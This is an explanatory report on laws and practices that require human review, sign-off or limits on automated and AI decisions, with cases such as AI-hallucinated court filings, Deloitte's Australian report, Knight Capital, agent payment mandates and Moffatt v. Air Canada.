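Even a rough comparison like Michigan's is not possible for Robodebt, because its method was unlawful. A human check would have helped if the officer had been free to ask the student's employer when she had worked. An officer told to approve any debt that followed the formula would have taken longer to send the same letters.

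### Why laws reserve refusals more often than grants

| Rule | Acts that need a person | What the rule leaves to software |
|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | Disciplining or dismissing an employee | Rejecting job applicants, choosing whom to promote |
| Platform Work Directive | Restricting, suspending or ending an account | Opening an account, offering jobs |
| California's health insurance law | Denying, delaying or changing care | Approving care |
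| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Acting on a match | Reporting that there is no match |

There are good reasons to reserve only refusals for human review. A claimant who wrongly loses her benefit may be unable to pay her rent, while an office that wrongly pays a claimant loses a small part of its budget. The office also has auditors to look for overpayments, but a refused claimant may have nobody to look for mistakes in her case. If an office grants 800 of every 1,000 claims, its staff have only the 200 refusals to read and can spend five times as long on each as they could if they read every file. The other 800 claimants presumably benefit from a shorter wait.

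The asymmetry also has drawbacks, and Michigan and Australia both show one of them. Claimants there received their benefits first and faced the accusation later. An automatically approved benefit can become a debt, and in Michigan the debt came with a penalty four times as large. An automatically approved loan can do similar damage to a borrower who cannot afford the repayments, and a rule about refusals doesn't apply because the loan was approved.

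When there is not enough for everyone, approving one person means refusing others. The employer who received 600 applications hired one person and rejected 599, but SB 947 does not cover hiring. An approval can also be a partial refusal. If an office awards £180 a week to a claimant who should get £240, it has approved her claim but denied her £60 a week. The Californian health law addresses some of this by reserving changes and delays, as well as denials, for a human. If it reserved only denials, an insurer could leave a request unanswered until the patient gave up.

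A wrong approval may harm other people. If software wrongly clears a driver after a complaint of assault, the Platform Work Directive does not require a person to review the case, because the account stays open. The rule exists to protect the driver's job, but his next passenger's safety is also at stake. A platform that wanted to protect both would have someone read the serious complaints, whatever the software's decision.

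### When an employer calls a tool advice

The reach of New York City's law on hiring tools depends heavily on how it defines them. Since July 2023 the city has required employers to have an independent auditor test certain automated tools for bias, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion, and the city's implementing rules narrow that phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people reached on other grounds.

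Suppose an employer gives up to 40 points for the software's score, 40 for an interview and 20 for a work sample, and hires nobody with fewer than 75. The software's score counts no more than the interview, so the employer can say that the tool is advisory. Yet a candidate who gets 14 points from the software cannot be hired, because full marks on the interview and work sample would bring her only to 74.

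The employer normally decides for itself whether the law applies. If it concludes that the law doesn't, it need not publish an audit, so a rejected applicant who finds none cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has one that it regards as advice, or is breaking the law.

SB 947 may lead to the same argument, since it does not define "primarily relies", as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out. An employer could give an automated productivity score 40 points out of 100 when deciding whom to dismiss, and claim that it relied on the managers' evaluations. This would be harder than in New York, because the employer would have the burden of proving it to the labor commissioner or a court. Requiring the employer to record the weights before using the system would help the employee, because the employer could not then choose them after she complained.

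## Publishing, filing and other official releases

An official release can affect anyone who relies on it, including people the issuer doesn't know, whereas an employer that dismisses the wrong person knows whom to contact. Suppose software drafts a listed company's results announcement and gives the yearly profit as €40 million when it was €14 million. While the announcement is a draft, it binds nobody, and an accountant can correct the figure in seconds. If the company publishes it at eight in the morning and corrects it at noon, some investors will have bought shares at too high a price in between, and the correction won't return their money.

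Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a law firm newsletter, describes a similar failure inside a court. A federal judge in Mississippi issued a temporary order against the state's restrictions on teaching about diversity in public schools. The order cited an appeal decision that does not exist, quoted invented passages of the legislation and attributed statements to fictitious people. The court said a law clerk had used a generative AI tool and that the draft should never have gone on the docket, the court's official record. If someone had caught the errors before the draft was filed, correcting them would have taken an afternoon at most. In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out the injunction that followed and sent the case to a different judge.

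Several sets of rules therefore require somebody to act before a document goes out, or at least to answer for it afterwards:

| Release | Who answers for it | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Filing a paper in a US federal court | The lawyer who presents it, or a party without a lawyer | A reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law |
| Publishing AI-written text on a matter of public interest in the EU | Whoever holds editorial responsibility | A review of the substance, or else a label |
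| Answering the public with a large model in a Chinese government office | The department | Content review, by people or by software |
| Advertising investments to the public in the US | A qualified supervisor at the firm | That person's approval |

### Signing a court filing

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, requires at least one lawyer to sign every paper that a party files in a US federal civil case. A party without a lawyer must sign it themselves. The court must strike an unsigned paper unless someone promptly corrects the omission.

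Under the rule quoted in Richmond (2025), the duty applies when a lawyer presents a paper to the court, "whether by signing, filing, submitting" or later arguing for it. The lawyer then certifies, among other things, that after a reasonable inquiry they believe existing law supports the arguments or there is a serious case for changing it. A lawyer can therefore let an AI tool write ten drafts of a brief without certifying anything until one goes to the court. States have similar rules, such as Tennessee Courts' *Rule 11.02*.

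In June 2025, the defendant's lawyer in the trademark case *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* filed a brief in New York that cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that he had found cases through an internet search, put the brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. When the court demanded an explanation, his reply contained another false citation, and so did the next brief he tried to file.

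In February 2026 Judge Failla held that a lawyer had broken Rule 11 by submitting cases he had not read, even if his whole account were true. She entered judgment against his client without ruling on the merits. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the opposing lawyer who had uncovered the false citations.

Under Rule 11, a party that wants a sanction must first give the opposing lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. If the filing cites cases that do not exist, that party has by then already paid someone to look for them. The 21-day period does not apply when a judge raises the problem on her own initiative, but under the *Flycatcher* ruling she must then find bad faith before imposing a sanction.

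### Publishing text on matters of public interest

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act requires organisations to disclose when they have used AI to write or alter text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, only the separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI content was delayed until 2 December, and only for systems already on the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

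In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission (2026) interprets "matters of public interest" broadly. Its examples include a summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, a listed company's reports to investors and a storm warning on a weather service's social media profile. The rule does not cover a fantasy novel, or a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it, since that summary has not been published.

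The guidelines define human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge, including at least fact-checking. Correcting grammar, having an editorial policy or giving cursory approval does not count. If one AI system writes an article, a second edits it and a person only checks the grammar, the publisher has to label it.

The review also has to cover the version that readers see. Suppose an editor checks and approves a 900-word article, and the newspaper's software then cuts it to 150 words for the home page. The short version may omit that the council's decision still needs the mayor's consent. Under the guidelines, a substantive change by AI after sign-off voids the exception, so the newspaper must review the short version or label it.

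Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The European Commission expects publishers to make the identity and contact details of the responsible person, company or office easy to find. Readers who spot an error then know whom to contact, which the applicants in the SCHUFA case and the Uber drivers could not count on.

Signing a voluntary code of practice is one way to show compliance. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) reports that signatories commit to having suitable policies for review before publication and to having someone with editorial responsibility. Media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures.

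Article 50(4) does not require the text to be true, so it allows a website to post an unreviewed article full of mistakes if the article is labelled as AI-generated. This makes sense for an overnight storm warning, when waiting for an official may be more dangerous than clumsy wording. It is less satisfactory for an article about a medicine's side effects, because a label gives readers reason to be careful but doesn't identify which claims are wrong. Text without a label may still have been written by AI and checked by an editor.

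### Government departments in China

China's guidance for officials leaves more of the checking to software. The Cyberspace Administration of China and the national economic planning agency jointly issued the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) as an orientation and "basic reference" for government departments. Departments must keep large models in a "supportive" role, label their output and prominently warn users about the models' limits. Suggested uses include drafting documents, answering the public's questions and warning of natural disasters.

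Departments must strictly enforce content review in services to the public and to businesses, but the guidelines let them choose reasonable measures. The guidelines list manual review alongside real-time controls on generated content and cross-checks between several models. A department could apparently let a chatbot tell a woman which pension she can claim if the answer passes a cross-check by a second model, without any official reading it. The guidelines also call for testing before launch and regular audits of the logs, though the audits may reveal a recurring error after some people have already acted on it.

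Cross-checking with a second model takes little effort and will catch some mistakes, but the two models may agree on a wrong answer if both learned the old pension age from the same outdated web pages. The New York lawyer's three rounds of AI review did not remove his 14 invented cases, and may have added some of them.

The guidelines require departments to assign safety and security duties, but not to have a named official approve each text. A wrong answer damages the department's credibility. The woman who claimed the wrong pension would have to complain to the department as a whole.

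### Approving investment advertising

Financial regulators required approval before release long before generative AI existed. Under Rule 2210 of FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory organisation, as it stood in 2025, a registered principal (a supervisor who has passed a qualifying exam) generally had to approve a retail communication before the firm used it. The firm had to record who approved it and when. In 2024, FINRA told firms that its rules apply to AI-generated material as to any other.

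A retail communication is one that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. If an adviser uses AI to write a paragraph about a bond fund and sends it to one client, the firm must supervise her correspondence but need not approve the paragraph in advance. If she sends it to 26 clients within 30 days, a principal must approve it first. The threshold focuses principals' time on the messages in which a mistake would reach the most people.

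A chatbot that gives 5,000 clients 5,000 different answers fits this scheme badly. Each answer reaches one person, so a firm could argue that none needs advance approval, although together they may reach more people than any of its advertisements. The principal could approve the chatbot's instructions and test its answers, but she would be approving a system and would not have seen the sentence that misled a particular client.

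Under the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a business without authorisation generally cannot promote an investment unless an authorised firm has approved the content. Since February 2024, the approving firm has usually needed specific permission from the financial regulator to do this for others. A firm that approves a misleading advertisement risks losing that permission, so it has a reason to read the advertisement carefully.

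### The report Deloitte delivered in Australia

No comparable rule covered the report that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The department paid about A$440,000 for a review of the rules and software used to penalise benefit recipients who miss obligations such as appointments. It published the report in July 2025.

Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher who knew the field, noticed that the report cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a judge in the 2019 court case on Robodebt. The quotation mattered because the department had asked whether another automated welfare system was operating lawfully.

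In October the department replaced the report with a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI model in the work. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

Rudge was not reassured, pointing out that the new version often replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which suggested that the original claim had not been based on any particular source. This is a more serious problem than a wrong citation. Correcting a mistyped title repairs a report if the consultant read the study before drawing the conclusion. But if software wrote the conclusion and the consultant looked for support only after a complaint, the new references show that somebody agrees with the conclusion, not that anyone examined the evidence before reaching it.

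Deloitte could have caught the errors by looking up its sources before delivery, and the department could have done the same before publication. The report listed about 140 references, and at three minutes each, one person could have confirmed that they existed in about seven hours, a trivial cost on a contract of that size. Neither organisation has publicly explained in any detail why its own check missed the errors. A department might naturally assume that an expensive expert had verified the footnotes, and a consultant might expect the client to read the draft closely.

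Article 50(4) might not close this gap if the same thing happened in the EU today. The guidelines exclude a consultant's advice to a client on complying with legislation, because the consultant has not published it. Once a ministry puts such a report on its website, the text informs the public about public administration. But the duty to label falls on the organisation that used the AI, and here the ministry would be publishing the consultant's report, perhaps without knowing that AI had written any of it. A ministry can avoid the problem by requiring consultants to disclose their use of AI and to confirm that a person has opened every source.

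### Signatures on unread text

A rule that requires a signature can produce signatures on text nobody has read. In a New York case involving the company LiveVideo, a brief carried the lawyer's typed signature and a leftover line from an AI tool offering "a revised and more coherent version of the text". The magistrate judge found that the lawyer had let others use his court login to file papers he did not write, review or authorise, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You’re Out* (2026).

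Rule 11 makes the signer answerable if he did not read the text, which gives him a reason to read it before filing, but it does not treat his signature as proof that he did. The *LiveVideo* court fined the lawyer and his client jointly and referred the lawyer to the court's grievance committee. In *Flycatcher*, the lawyer's ignorance that the cases were invented was no defense, because he knew that his way of working was likely to produce invented cases.

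How well this works depends partly on what checking costs. Checking 60 citations at five minutes each takes five hours, worth $2,875 at the $575 hourly rate that Judge Failla accepted for the opposing lawyer in *Flycatcher*. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed US decisions involving lawyers and AI-invented material. Among the 158 with a monetary penalty or fee award, the median amount was $3,000. A lawyer who could not bill for checking and expected to be caught half the time would, on average, come out ahead financially by not checking. But most lawyers presumably also care about their reputation and licence, and the client in *Flycatcher* lost the whole case.

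The figures come from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database that the French lawyer Damien Charlotin maintains. It counts decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed. The total was 2,334 cases worldwide on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). A barrister's separate count, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the UK by late October.

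Only some of the 2,334 entries concern sanctioned lawyers. Of the 1,492 US entries that Vaquill counted on 12 October, 885 concerned people who represented themselves and so had no law licence to lose. Lawyers were involved in 587, and the database recorded a professional sanction in 116 of those. Other entries record only a warning or a demand for an explanation.

The early sanctions did not stop the practice. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, after they had cited at least six invented decisions and then supplied fake copies of them. Although the case became famous, US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Lawyers' use of AI probably grew quickly too, so the share of AI-assisted filings with invented cases may have fallen, but nobody knows how many AI-assisted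 filings there are.

The worldwide quarterly count has started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. It stood at 117 with more than five weeks of the fourth quarter left. Some of the drop may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. He attributes the decline largely to better AI tools. If he is right, signers have fewer invented cases to miss and may not be checking more carefully. A tool that cites only real cases can still misstate what they decided, which a lawyer would notice only by reading them.

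Sanctions also require someone to find the error after release. In a lawsuit, the opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to look, and Judge Failla's fee award pays for that work. Most of the other releases in this section have no such opponent. Deloitte's errors came to light because one academic happened to know the literature, and a false sentence in a ministry's leaflet on parking permits may never be read by anyone who knows enough to spot it.

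Courts also have to decide how to treat a signer who had little chance to check. Keckley (2026) reports in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* that a Delaware magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. Sparing him was humane because he had the least time to prevent the error, but it also gives the next local counsel less reason to refuse to file a brief he has not checked.

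Florida has made the duty more specific. In late May 2026, its Supreme Court amended the state's court rules to require that filings include a statement verifying that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). A careless lawyer can include that statement without checking, just as they can sign a brief without checking it. But the rule gives a lawyer who receives a brief an hour before the deadline a specific question to ask whoever wrote it, and a good reason to request more time if nobody can answer.

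## Payments, trades and contracts

A lawyer's signature doesn't show whether he has read the brief, and he could put the same signature on a different one. EU payment law ties a customer's confirmation more closely to what is being confirmed. Since September 2019, banks have generally had to make sure that the code confirming an online payment works only for that payment's amount and recipient. This rule is older than AI agents that can make payments, as are the limits that regulators imposed on automated share trading, where nobody has time to confirm each order.

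### A code for one payment

When a customer starts an electronic payment, her bank must apply strong customer authentication, according to an answer about the payment services directive from the European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator. She proves who she is with at least two of three kinds of evidence: something she knows, such as a password; something she has, such as her phone; and something she is, such as her fingerprint. If she pays online, the bank must also link this proof to a specific amount and payee, which is called dynamic linking. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) contains the detailed requirements.

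Suppose the manager with the €4,800 invoice pays it through her bank's ordinary website. A typical sequence, based on a description by the security company OneSpan, in *Performing dynamic linking in a compliant, convenient way*, is:

1. She enters the amount and the account number, and the bank sends a notification to her phone.
2. The bank's app shows her the amount and the payee.
3. She confirms with her fingerprint. The phone is the thing she has, and the fingerprint is the thing she is.
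4. The phone calculates a code from the payment details and sends it to the bank.
5. The bank checks that the code matches the order. It accepts the code only once.

Malicious software on her computer might replace the account number with a thief's. If it does so before step 2, her phone shows the wrong payee and she can refuse. If it does so after step 4, the change invalidates the code, as would any change to the amount or payee. The thief therefore has to get her to confirm the wrong details on her own phone.

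Dynamic linking would not have helped with the original mistake, in which the company's software retrieved the account number of a firm with a similar name. The phone would have shown €4,800 and that firm as the payee, and her code would have been valid for exactly that payment. The rule ensures that the bank makes the payment she approved, but she would still need to compare the screen with the invoice to notice that the money was going to the wrong firm.

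The link is also looser when she pays 120 invoices at once, because the code for a batch has to be specific only to the total amount and the specified payees. Someone who submitted a question to the European Banking Authority called it impractical to make a payer aware of every payee in a large batch, and another question mentioned files with thousands of account numbers. Read literally, the requirement would not catch a swap inside the batch. If one supplier should get €4,800 and another €480, exchanging the two amounts changes neither the total nor the list of payees. A bank can prevent this by calculating the code from the whole file, much as software can tie an approval of an AI agent's work to one exact action.

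### Limits on automated trading

In much of share trading, a person cannot approve each order before it is sent. A broker's software may split one customer's order into dozens of smaller ones and send them to several exchanges within a second. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) therefore adopted its market access rule in 2010, which requires automatic checks at the point where a person would otherwise approve the order.

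The rule requires brokers with direct access to the markets to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, as well as orders that look wrong because of their price or size or because they duplicate others. Brokers must review the controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. People at the firm set the limits, and the software applies them before each order leaves the firm.

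The EU's technical standards on algorithmic trading, which have applied since January 2018, take a similar approach. Trading firms must set limits on the price, value and volume of orders before they reach the market, and their monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. Firms must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders in an emergency.

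A limit can stop the first bad order, while a kill function depends on someone noticing a problem and cannot reverse trades that have gone through.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker whose trading made up about a tenth of the volume in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its order router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. This account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

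The router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them out until it had bought or sold the right number of shares. Days earlier, a technician had missed one of the router's eight servers when installing new code. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched the function on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the part of the program that counted completed shares, so once the old function was switched on, the server kept sending orders for customers whose requests it had already filled.

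Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but their monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened, produced no automatic alerts, did not display the limits that applied, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The position was in an account that also held positions from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where it came from. The technology team then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that worked correctly, which triggered the old function on those servers too.

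Still, 45 minutes is long enough to disconnect a router, so the speed of trading is only part of the explanation. Knight had no procedures for when staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system. An employee who disconnected one on a hunch at the start of the trading day would have left customers' orders unfilled, and might have been wrong. Knight had also missed a warning. Starting at about 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

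Even a prompt human reaction would have been expensive. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes, so at that rate, stopping the orders after five minutes would still have left a loss of around $50 million. An automatic limit could have acted much sooner. The account in which the position built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to the software that sent the orders. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, an average of roughly $2.5 million a second, so at an even pace a working limit would have stopped the orders within about a second.

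Some other investors also paid too much or sold for too little, because in 37 stocks Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%. Knight settled with the SEC for $12 million, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

Limits set beforehand can become a formality too. The rule had been in force for a year, and Knight's staff had concluded that the company complied with it. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading. It fixed that desk's system but did not broadly examine whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

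When people are too slow to judge each action, they control the system through limits they set beforehand. The person who sets a limit needs the same authority, competence, information and time as a reviewer, but needs them weeks earlier, before there is a particular order to review. A $2 million limit stops a runaway order router, but lets through any number of bad orders that stay below it.

### Agreeing to a purchase before it exists

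Shopping agents fall between these two cases. There is usually time to ask the customer, but the point of the agent is not to have to. Era Sakhuja, a policy analyst, explains the difficulty in *When AI starts spending, India needs a new grammar of consent* by comparing a fixed subscription with an agent that buys household goods for up to ₹3,000 a week:

| | Consent to an exact purchase | Consent to a range |
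|---|---|---|
| What the customer agrees to | One company, one price, one date each month | Household goods when they run low, from the cheapest reliable seller, within the weekly budget |
| What the agent chooses | Nothing | The goods, the seller, the price and the day |
| What the bank could check | Whether the amount, date and payee match | Whether the week's spending is within the budget |
| What can still go wrong | The customer has forgotten the subscription | The agent spends ₹2,900 on the wrong things |

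Consent to a range fits badly with dynamic linking, which requires the customer to agree to a specific amount and payee. Neither has been set when she gives the agent its instructions. EU law makes one small allowance for card payments whose final price is not known in advance, as at a petrol pump. The customer can agree to the exact sum that her bank blocks, and the authentication code is specific to that sum. But this allowance only covers an uncertain amount at a seller she has already chosen.

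Payment companies are trying to solve the problem by recording the customer's instructions in a form others can check. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as first published in September 2025, uses digitally signed records called mandates. A customer who is present signs the finished shopping cart, with the goods and the price. A customer who wants the agent to buy later without her signs her conditions instead, such as a price ceiling and a deadline. Altering a signed mandate invalidates the signature. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps sellers verify which agent they are dealing with and what it may do, according to *Agentic payments need clear consent and security rules* (Rai, 2026). The Payments Association, an industry body, notes in *Agentic commerce in UK retail* that all four global card networks have launched frameworks for agent payments.

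The protection depends on what the mandate contains. Sakhuja recommends limits on purpose, value, time and type of seller, and a single place where the user can withdraw permission immediately. The value limit has to cover the total as well as each purchase. With only a ₹500 cap per purchase, an agent could spend ₹20,000 in forty purchases without breaking a rule. Sakhuja also wants a record of what the user asked for, how the agent understood it and why it paid, because a log entry with only an amount and a seller's name would not settle a dispute over whether the agent was allowed to choose that seller.

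An AI agent can follow its mandate exactly and still buy something the user doesn't want. Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?* gives the example of a consumer who asks an AI assistant to find the best deal on running shoes and receives a pair he would never have chosen. If he had set a limit of €120 and the shoes cost €118, the payment would look authorised, and his complaint would be about the choice of shoes. In the EU he can normally return goods bought online within 14 days, so the mistake would cost him little. He would have no such right if the agent had booked a flight on the wrong date.

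The EU's payment services directive also treats the two kinds of consent differently after the payment. If a customer authorised a card payment without specifying the exact amount, and the seller took more than she could reasonably have expected, she can ask her bank for a refund within eight weeks. If she agreed to the exact amount, she can't. The refund rule would protect someone whose agent paid an unexpectedly high price, but not the owner of the €118 shoes.

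It is harder to say who should pay when an agent ignores its instructions. Nirav Kamdar, Amazon Pay's chief technology officer, suggested at a conference that the customer might bear the loss if the mandate lacked proper safeguards, while the regulated company responsible for the agent might bear it if the agent went outside a clear mandate (reported in Lukka's *BFSI Summit*, 2026). This division is reasonable, but applying it requires someone to produce the mandate. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised.

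### What financial regulators said in 2026

In March the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, announced that it would consider whether payments made by AI agents needed new or different regulation, according to Payment Expert (2026). The FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance then recommended work on permissions, authentication and consumer control for financial agents, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

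In July the UK Treasury opened a consultation on payment services law. It accepted that the existing regulations predate AI and might not fully accommodate agents, and asked whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments should change. The law firm Pinsent Masons expects new rules on consent, because strong customer authentication was designed for payments that people start themselves and works poorly for an agent making many purchases. The UK has its own version of the dynamic linking requirement, and the government plans to move the authentication rules into the FCA's rulebook, where they will be easier to amend.

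Another government proposal, which covers recurring payments in general, might help with the missing mandate. It could require banks to let a payment company file a customer's mandate for a series of payments with them. The bank could then check each payment against the mandate and refuse any outside its limits.

By October the FCA was planning a framework for agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, PYMNTS reported in *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). In November the FCA said that, in the meantime, firms should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent is allowed to do. They should also consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all, and what liabilities they would take on, according to Albu (2026) in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*.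 The firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance, even if another company supplied the AI. So each British bank currently has to make its own decision about agent payments.

The law firm Osborne Clarke sees no bar in principle to agent payments in the EU, but thinks the difficulty is delegating authority in a way that satisfies existing rules. The Euro Banking Association (2026), an industry body separate from the European Banking Authority, recommends strict limits on what agents can decide and "human in command" checkpoints for critical decisions. India's payments body, NPCI, is preparing a framework for small purchases by agents and a registry of approved agents. Sakhuja observes that a registry can identify the agent that made a bad purchase but cannot determine who should bear the loss.

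### Contracts that no person read

A payment usually carries out a contract, and the law has long allowed machines to make contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, two companies' software can form a contract even if no one knew what the programs did or reviewed the terms. A federal law of 2000 adds that the software's action must be legally attributable to the person it binds. Under the UN's 2005 convention on electronic contracts, no one can escape a contract merely because no person reviewed each step. A 2024 UN model law, which countries can copy, generally attributes an automated system's actions to whoever uses it.

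Suppose a restaurant chain's AI purchasing agent orders 10,000 crates of lemons when the kitchens need 1,000, and the supplier's software accepts. Nobody at either company has read the order, but the chain is in principle bound by it. The supplier cannot inspect the chain's software, and it could not safely ship anything if buyers could disown their own systems' orders. The chain chose the software and could have capped the size of its orders.

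The UN model law offers countries an optional clause for obvious mistakes. Under this clause, the supplier could not rely on the order if the chain could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew that or should have known. If the chain had ordered 1,000 crates every month for three years, the supplier should probably have checked the order with the chain.

The 1999 act has a separate rule for individuals. A shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a seller's website can undo the order if the site gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, provided she reports it promptly and has not benefited from the goods. A seller can avoid this risk by adding a page that shows her the order before she confirms it. The law thus encourages a takeover point without requiring one, and gives control to the customer because only she knows how many items she wants.

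### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A company can also be liable for what its software tells customers before they buy. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that travellers could claim the reduction within 90 days after the ticket was issued, even if they had already flown. It linked to a page that gave the airline's real policy, which excluded claims after travel. Moffatt booked two flights at full price and claimed the reduction within a week, but the airline refused.

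In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

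The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. The airline had failed to take reasonable care to give its customer accurate information, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. The tribunal did not find that the chatbot had made a contract to refund the fare, but the damages equaled the difference between the full and reduced fares, much as they would have if it had found one.

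The Canadian lawyer Sookman (2024) sees the decision as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. It is also a weak precedent. Steve Hedley, a legal academic, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). Air Canada gave no evidence about the kind of chatbot it used and did not submit the contract terms it wanted to rely on. A better-prepared airline might have done better with a disclaimer in its terms, though probably not by arguing that the chatbot was a separate entity.

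### Paying for mistakes instead of approving each answer

No rule required an Air Canada employee to approve the chatbot's answer. Suppose a chatbot gives 200,000 answers a month and an employee needs one minute to check each. Checking them all would take over 3,300 hours a month, or about 21 full-time employees. If one answer in 10,000 misleads a customer at a cost of C$650, the company would owe C$13,000 a month. Requiring the checks would be wasteful. Since the company bears the loss, it has a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent it. It might correct the chatbot, have it quote the official policy word for word, or send only questions about refunds to a person. A year before the ruling, Air Canada's representative had told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

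This works only if the people harmed by the mistakes make claims. Moffatt pursued the airline for fifteen months over a sum that many people would have written off. If only one misled customer in twenty does the same, the company bears 5% of the cost of its errors and has far less reason to fix them. Money also has to be an adequate remedy, as it is for an overpriced ticket. It is less adequate for a patient whose insurer wrongly refused an operation, which helps explain why California allows only a licensed professional to make that refusal.

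Holding users to what their machines agree to is also harsher when the user is a consumer. Air Canada could test its chatbot, change it, and spread the losses over millions of tickets. A man whose shopping agent buys two non-refundable flights to Birmingham, Alabama, instead of Birmingham, England, can do none of these. The 1999 act lets an individual undo her own error when dealing with someone else's software, but its wording doesn't cover an error by her own agent. Under Kamdar's division of losses, the company behind the agent might have to pay for the tickets if the man can show he named the country.

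## How well human reviewers catch errors

Laws that reserve a dismissal or a refusal for a person rely on that person noticing when the software is wrong. Experiments on doctors, recruiters, bankers and programmers give some idea of how often reviewers notice. They tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong (automation bias), and they stop paying attention when a system asks for their approval too often (approval fatigue). They can also lose the skill to judge work they no longer do themselves. Rare errors are hard to catch even for reviewers without these problems.

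### Why a good reviewer learns to approve

Suppose a system produces 1,000 results, of which 10 are wrong. A reviewer catches 8 of the 10, but she also flags about 50 of the 990 correct results (5%) because something in them looks odd.

| | She flags it | She approves it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong results | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Right results | 50 | 940 | 990 |

Only 8 of the reviewer's 58 flags, about 14%, point to a real error. A colleague checks the other 50 and finds nothing wrong. Her verdict is correct on 948 of the 1,000 results, while someone who approved everything unread would be correct on 990. If her manager counts the needless flags against her, or if she just remembers them, she will learn to approve results she would otherwise have flagged.

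Suppose a system makes 10 errors, and a reviewer flags 8 of them along with 50 correct results. If each of the 58 flags leads to a thorough second check, 2 errors remain. If she instead reverses every result she flagged, she corrects 8 errors but introduces 50, which leaves 52. A reviewer who catches most of a system's mistakes can therefore still make its results worse if she reverses them without a second check.

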